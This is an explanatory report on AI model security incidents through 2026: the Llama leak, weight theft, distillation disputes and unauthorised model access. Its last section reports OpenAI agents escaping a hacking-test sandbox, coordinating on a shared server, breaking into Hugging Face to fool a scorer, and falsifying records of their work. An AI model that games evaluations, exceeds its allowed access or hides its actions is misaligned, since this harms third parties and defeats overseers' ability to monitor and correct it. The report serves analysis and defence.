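People were also modifying the leaked model. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. It followed instructions much better than the original and cost less than $600 to make. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline because it gave false answers and was becoming more expensive to run, but the training examples and code stayed public, so others could make their own Alpaca.

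A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned another version of Llama, called Vicuna, and at first published only the differences between its weights and the original's. This complied with Meta's licence because the differences were useless without the original weights. But anyone with a leaked copy of Llama could add the differences to it to get Vicuna.

Fine-tuning a model or storing its weights in fewer bits changes the files, so a search for exact copies of the leaked files would miss these versions. Even if Meta had somehow deleted every original copy, people would still have had models that did the same things, often better. The number of derivative models can grow quickly. Meta (2024) told the US Copyright Office that developers shared more than 600 of them on Hugging Face within a week of the release of the later Llama 3 in 2024.

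### The senators' letter and Meta's answer

On 6 June the two senators who led the subcommittee on privacy and technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta had distributed Llama so freely that it should have expected the weights to spread. They also complained that Llama would write a note for a fraudster posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused.

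The senators asked Meta nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers. This would have kept the weights at Meta, though the senators accepted that some research is much harder without access to the weights.

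Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but he told his staff that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta does not appear to have published a formal reply. The letter came three months after the leak, too late to help recover the weights, but it could have made the company more cautious about its next model.

On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta made Llama 2 available for almost anyone to download, under a licence that restricted some uses. It then had little reason to pursue copies of the older models.

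### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model for military use. According to the version in the Taipei Times (2024), six researchers from three institutions had described the work in a paper that June. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions to support operational decisions. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogue records, a small number for this purpose. The paper did not say exactly how anyone would use ChatBIT.

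ChatBIT probably did not result from the leak, though people sometimes cite it as an example. The Taipei Times identifies the underlying model as Llama 2 13B, which Meta had published deliberately. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it only "Llama-13B", which could mean the leaked generation. If the Taipei Times is right, ChatBIT's developers could have downloaded the model from an official source.

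Meta said that military use broke its terms. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that such a ban is hard to enforce once a model is public. Meta could therefore hardly control the model it had released on purpose any better than the ones that had leaked, and in both cases it had to learn from others how people were using its weights.

### How much harm the leak did

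When the weights leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", in a post quoted in Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Three months later, the senators could point only to minor misuse. People had used Llama to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators' letter also mentioned false answers from Alpaca, but Alpaca was made by Stanford researchers, the sort of people Meta had wanted to have the weights.

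Some harm has probably gone unrecorded, since investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a fraudulent message. But the leaked files were the only way for the general public, including criminals, to get a free model of roughly this quality for less than three months. On 25 May, an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-40B, an open model that was at least comparable, and Llama 2 followed in July.

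Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that the release of Llama was not "an unacceptable risk". He said the models were smaller and less capable than the best closed ones, and not dramatically bigger than what volunteers had already published. He thought Llama had made little difference to the spread of language models, given that Falcon was available. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had worked on anti-spam systems, argued that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. His company was building an open reproduction of Llama's training data, so he had a stake in the debate, but his point about cost was reasonable in 2023.

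The benefits are easier to identify. Programmers with no connection to a university or large company learned to run language models on cheap hardware, and students could study the internals of a model they would otherwise have had to rent. Llama.cpp became a standard tool for running open models. Researchers with official access could have done some of this work anyway, and Llama 2 would have made the rest possible a few months later, so the leak mainly sped up the work.

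On this evidence, the leak did little damage and probably more good than harm. That verdict depends on how little the models could do.

### How far open models trail in 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. The largest version of Llama 2, which was better than any of the leaked models, scores 113. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. The difference is almost five times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

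Epoch also measures how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching.

Other researchers have also compared open models with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of hacking ability in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, its American counterpart, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since the closed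 frontier reached the score of Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Estimate | Month in 2026 | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days |

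The estimates use different tests, so the lower figure in December does not prove that the gap has narrowed. The true lag may be longer than Epoch's general figure, since companies with closed models do not always release their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones. All the estimates are also based on past models, and AISI warns that its result does not predict when open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

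### Does the added risk stay small?

The important quantity in the debate over open weights is added risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with a published model than they could already do with search engines, ordinary software and the closed models on sale. Llama added very little risk in 2023. The added risk is more worrying for models that can carry out much of an attack themselves.

AISI tested this on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. GLM-5.2 did not finish the attack, and the network had no defenders, but the attempt cost only about $46. Built-in safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers then asked again. In a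 joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder, though it was well behind the leading American models.

Open models also threaten patching, the remedy that eventually contained EternalBlue. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The fixes were already public in Firefox's source code, so the model could use them to find the flaws in the older version.

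Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself in the July breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can. The NHS's slow patching before WannaCry supports his point. Defenders also lose less than attackers if a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, since the developer can still give trusted defenders access.

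Keeping one model closed may achieve little if a rival publishes an equally capable one a few months later. AISI responds that those months give defenders time to prepare with the best closed models. How much the delay helps depends on whether hospitals and companies use it to repair their systems. A developer that waits can still publish later, but Meta could not recall Llama's weights once they had leaked.

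## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, stolen weights and distillation

Politicians and reporters use the word "theft" for three different acts. An outsider may use an AI model without permission while it stays on the company's machines. Someone may copy the weights, as happened to Meta's Llama in 2023, and so have the model itself. Or a rival may record a model's answers and train its own model on them, a method known as distillation. The rival doesn't get the original model, but its own model gains some of the same abilities.

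| What the outsider does | What the outsider gains | Can the owner end it? | How the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model without permission | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Yes, but the outsider keeps the answers | Unfamiliar users in the logs |
| Copies the weights | The whole model, with no time limit | No | A very large transfer of data out of the network |
| Trains another model on the outputs | Some of the model's abilities | The owner can stop further collection only | Many accounts sending similar requests |

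### Mythos Preview in the wrong hands

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic approved more than 40 organisations.

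A group of outsiders told Bloomberg that they had been using Mythos since that same day. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. According to The Next Web, the group had used the model regularly for those two weeks and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when the story appeared.

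The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but there is less evidence of how the group used it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* cites Bloomberg's report that the group carried out no attacks and gave Mythos harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. This is plausible for a club of enthusiasts, but the report seems to rest on what the group and a source close to it told a reporter. The source also said that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement to Bloomberg mentioned only Mythos Preview.

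Anthropic confirmed on 22 April, one day after the story broke, that it was investigating the reported access. It told CBS News that the access had come through an outside contractor's systems, and that it had found no breach beyond them and no damage to its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). These were early findings, and Anthropic does not appear to have published fuller ones.

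Anthropic clearly failed the second test of control, since it could not decide who used Mythos. It probably failed the first as well. The company said it was investigating "a report", and if it had known about the group earlier, it would presumably have shut the group out. It could still pass the third test, because the weights had not left the machines that served the model, so Anthropic could close the group's access, just as it could take Mythos 5 offline that June. For two weeks, though, this power was of no use because the company apparently did not know about the group's access.

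Ending the group's access would not have taken back what it had already obtained. That matters little for a few websites, but a criminal with two weeks of access to Mythos might have found unknown flaws in common software, and could have kept exploiting each one until the manufacturer found and fixed it.

The case also shows how hard it is to restrict a model to trusted users when there are many of them. If each of 40 organisations independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in each month, the chance that at least one did so in a given month would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. Contractors create more places where access controls can fail, and in April a contractor's systems did fail. Tech Brew noted that the Discord group had gained access to Mythos before CISA, the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity. The restriction still helped, because access by a few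 curious hobbyists is much less dangerous than a public release.

### How well the weights are protected

A thief who copied the weights of a model like Mythos and had the data-centre chips to run it could use it for years, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

The most widely used scale for protection against the theft of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

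| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
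| 5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer employees access to the weights, and prepare for dishonest insiders. It did not think any company could soon reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

Limiting outgoing traffic is a useful defence because a model's weights are far larger than the answers it sends to users. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to ten megabits a second, copying them takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff far more time to notice.

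Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to impose such limits as part of a set of protections called ASL-3. The company designed these to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is close to RAND's third level but falls short of it on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not show that the company has reached them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at only the second level in early 2026. No laboratory appears to have published an independent audit that assigns it a level, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own descriptions and the outcomes of actual attacks.

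In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that develops cyber tools for the US military and government, tested Anthropic's defences under the company's scheme for rewarding people who find flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success. The start-up then deployed AI agents, which got in within 12 hours and reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the scheme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

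If Anthropic is right about the weights, the result is partly reassuring because it suggests they were better protected than the personnel files. It is less reassuring about RAND's scale, which describes attackers by their staff, time and money, because AI agents reduce how much of each an attack needs. An unchanged defence that would once have held off ten professionals for months may now hold off far fewer.

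Other companies' systems played a part in several of Anthropic's security failures in 2026. The outsiders who gained access in April came through a contractor's systems, and Cathedral's agents exploited business software from other suppliers. Between those two incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced three break-ins by Anthropic's own models to an incorrect setting in a third party's test environment, and acknowledged "a failure of operational security".

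### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, Linwei Ding copied confidential Google files to a personal account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. He had joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered the design of Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They could help a competitor build a better computer for training models, but they did not include model weights, so nobody could use them to run a Google model.

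Reports differ on how much he took, mainly because they count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while a later indictment alleged more than 1,000. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

While still employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that planned to build systems for training large models. Zhisuan said in a document that it had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it look as though he was in the office. According to the original indictment, Google found the copied files only at the end of December 2023, 19 months after the first upload. It searched its records of his past network activity after learning that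 he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the seven trade-secret convictions stand. He ruled that the prosecution had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government.

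On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect the seriousness of what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google's costs of about $189,000 and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000.

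Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, five Chinese entities in all, in October. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The punishments may discourage other engineers, but they cannot undo what anyone has already learned from the files.

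### Why so few weight thefts are known

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain the companies' model weights illegally, and for details of the companies' defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing one advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to endanger all of humanity.

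Alper reported the story for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation, and noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. The five companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published a reply to Khanna since. Earlier, in April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) had released letters asking nine technology companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats.

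The small number of known cases is little comfort, because thefts may not usually come to light. As with the NSA's tools, the owner still has the original after a theft, and the public may not hear of it for years. If the thief runs the copy in a private data centre, the owner can see no trace of it, and a state would have strong reason to keep quiet. A company that discovers a theft may fear for its reputation or share price, and an intelligence agency that learns of one may keep it secret to protect its source.

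The lack of public reports is only strong evidence against a theft if the public would probably hear about one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen the weights of a frontier model. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 4 per cent if the public would hear about such a theft nine times out of ten, but only to about 26 per cent if the public would hear about it one time in five. Nobody knows how likely the public would be to hear, but Google's failure to notice Ding for 19 months and the two weeks of unnoticed use of Mythos both suggest that the chance is not close to nine in ten.

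There is some better evidence that Chinese companies, at least, do not have the weights of the leading American models. They send those models millions of questions, which they would have less reason to do if they had the weights. This argument does not apply to intelligence agencies, which might steal a model and never share it with a commercial laboratory.

### Distillation and the figures behind the accusations

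Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. They send the large "teacher" model many questions, record its answers, and adjust the weights of the smaller "student" model until it gives similar answers. The student learns most from answers that include the teacher's reasoning, because it can then copy the steps as well as the result. Many companies therefore hide their models' reasoning from users or show only a shortened version.

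American companies object when a competitor distils their models, which breaks their terms of service. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had traced them through internet addresses and other data about the requests. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek, but without comparable figures.

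These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and is the only one that can see the traffic. But it named the companies and gave separate totals for each, which would be risky to invent. The figures are also more likely to be too low than too high, since Anthropic can count only the accounts it caught.

In April the White House issued a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to take the abilities of American models. Semafor reported that the administration promised to work with AI companies against these campaigns, and that the companies had already begun sharing information about distillation attempts. The following week two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into Chinese models, according to MeriTalk.

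The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed in September with a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, explains that the aim is to capture a model's outputs and understand its reasoning, then train a different model.

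The Chinese government rejects the claim that its companies have used distillation unfairly. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that in late July it threatened to answer any American penalties with its own. The companies have said little. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer before the 2026 accusations, in the paper on its R1 model that *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This could reasonably explain some similarities between models, but it cannot explain thousands of fraudulent accounts.

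An owner who detects distillation can close the accounts involved, but the people behind them can open others. They also keep the answers they have collected and whatever their model has learned from them. If they publish that model's weights, anyone can download a model with those abilities.

### How much Kimi K3 owes to Claude

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. According to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026), the release showed that the company was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice stealing, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

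The government has not published that evidence. Even if it is sound, it would show that Moonshot distilled American models, but not how much this improved K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from the skill of the company's own engineers.

If each of the 3.4 million answers Anthropic attributed to Moonshot was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), they would total 3.4 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many, so copied answers could not replace the general training that gives a model most of its knowledge. But small sets of examples can have a large effect later in training. Stanford's researchers needed only 52,000 to make a Llama model follow instructions. Good examples of long programming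 tasks might do as much for a modern model, and they are expensive to produce without another model to copy from.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took the stronger view in a joint report with the select committee on China in November, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. In the same finding, the committees said that American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which is a separate source of progress. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have better evidence than they could publish.

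One of the committees' examples doesn't fit this finding well. They cite an American developer's assessment that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, builds cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. But Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so Zhipu would have struggled to collect its answers in large numbers. Zhipu may have trained its model on answers from later American models that were easier to access, or its engineers may have worked out much of the method themselves.

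Transformer argues that chips matter more than distillation. According to Kratsios, Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. His remarks suggest that American models' answers are not enough to keep up, but they do not show that the answers are unimportant, because a company needs chips to train on them too.

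A proper test would train K3 twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. Only Moonshot could do this, and it would gain nothing by publishing the outcome. Outsiders can look for signs of Claude's style in K3's writing, but a model can also learn that style from the many pages of AI-written text on the web.

On the public evidence, Moonshot probably did train on Claude's answers, but the claim that most of K3's ability came from them is unproven. If distillation accounts for most of the progress in Chinese models, closing accounts and punishing the companies responsible could leave those models well behind. If it mainly saves time, the same measures would delay them by some months, and controls on chips would probably do more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would benefit his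 company commercially, as well as compulsory safety tests for open and closed models before release.

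## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of agents that it was running on its own computers. Hundreds of them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face shut the intruders out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own. This differed from the leaks and thefts of 2016 to 2026, in which people took software or passed it on.

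### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was a research model that only a few employees used. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In July the company had called this model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August OpenAI said it had never intended to release the model.

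The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

Many of the tasks are impossible, though nobody intended this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, and in OpenAI's tests every model has failed the same 198 tasks (22 per cent). Agents given impossible tasks rarely gave up. Some had enough computing time to run for days and used it to look for other ways to pass.

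From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared server, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

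The agents got out of the test environment through previously unknown flaws in the same server, which supplied them with software packages.

### When it happened

These are the dates in OpenAI's technical report:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairing the server |
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
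| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | After an alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down |

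Other sources give different dates, partly because they count from different events. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by Dubach, starts on 9 July with the first action the company could recover. It gives the same date, 11 July, for the agents' entry into the production systems, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, dates the attack from 9 to 16 July, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The later end date may come from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

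### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also obtained passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, a figure skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

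*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

The agents also used an account at another company to store stolen material and took over a machine a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in later test runs moved deep into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

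Neither OpenAI nor METR reported that any model weights had left the company. OpenAI's report does not explicitly rule this out, but its detailed account of what the agents took does not mention weights. As a precaution, OpenAI later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

Because the agents were still running on OpenAI's machines, the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. It began stopping them about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. Finding everything took longer, and OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model ten days after the alert.

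Most of the attack had ended before either company deliberately stopped it. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it does not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Without the earlier interruption, the agents might have gone further.

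### Why the agents attacked

The investigators inferred the agents' motives mainly from their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

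Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. They searched Hugging Face because they expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scoring worked.

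The agents were trying to defeat a check of their records, but OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read them. They could have passed just by submitting the flags.

OpenAI gives a slightly different explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were focused more on the scorer than on solutions, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. METR's explanation fits the messages better, though the agents probably didn't all focus on the same thing. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither suggests that they aimed to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

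Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because it seemed useful to the group and because they tended to help other agents. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20 per cent of those METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7 per cent faked small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the target was the automated scorer, not a person. But one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, though the change never took effect.

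METR's evidence is unusually detailed, but the team had too much text to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made mistakes, often interpreted the agents' behaviour too charitably, and might have lied without anyone noticing. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The central findings match OpenAI's and Hugging Face's reconstructions of the attack, which makes a serious error about the main events less likely.

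### A security lapse or misaligned behaviour?

On one reading, the breach was a failure of computer security, and better isolation would have contained the agents whatever they tried. OpenAI gave them a shared login to a server that could reach the internet and relied on that server's software to keep them in. The test conditions were also unusual, with impossible tasks, very long runs and no filters. OpenAI says that in early experiments, the software and instructions it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

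That result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a much lower rate may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers where there had been 700. A single agent started the message board, and another found the first working Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest.

The second reading is that the models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals or used methods their developers did not want. The agents ignored an instruction to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software by testing how the original behaved, but it found a way into where the original was stored and copied it. The training system counted this as a success, which made the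 model more likely to do such things again. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often.

Both readings are partly right. The security flaws explain how the agents got out, and the training helps explain why so many of them exploited those flaws. OpenAI largely accepts this. It has described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and its plans include both stronger isolation and changes to training. Stronger isolation is probably easier to check than changes to training, since testers can try to break out of a sandbox, but it will be harder to maintain if each new model is better at finding flaws.

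Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988. Intent would be an obvious obstacle to a prosecution. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

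### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger before July. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Others got online by another route that day and used passwords they had found to write to Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI kept using the shared server.

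On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. On 5 July staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by early the next day agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt server.

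These warnings were harder to interpret because hacking, an alarming sign on most company networks, is what agents are supposed to do in a hacking test. That excuse is weaker for 5 July, when staff knew that someone had taken over a server outside the exercise. Staff had also seen the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not then know about it or understand its importance.

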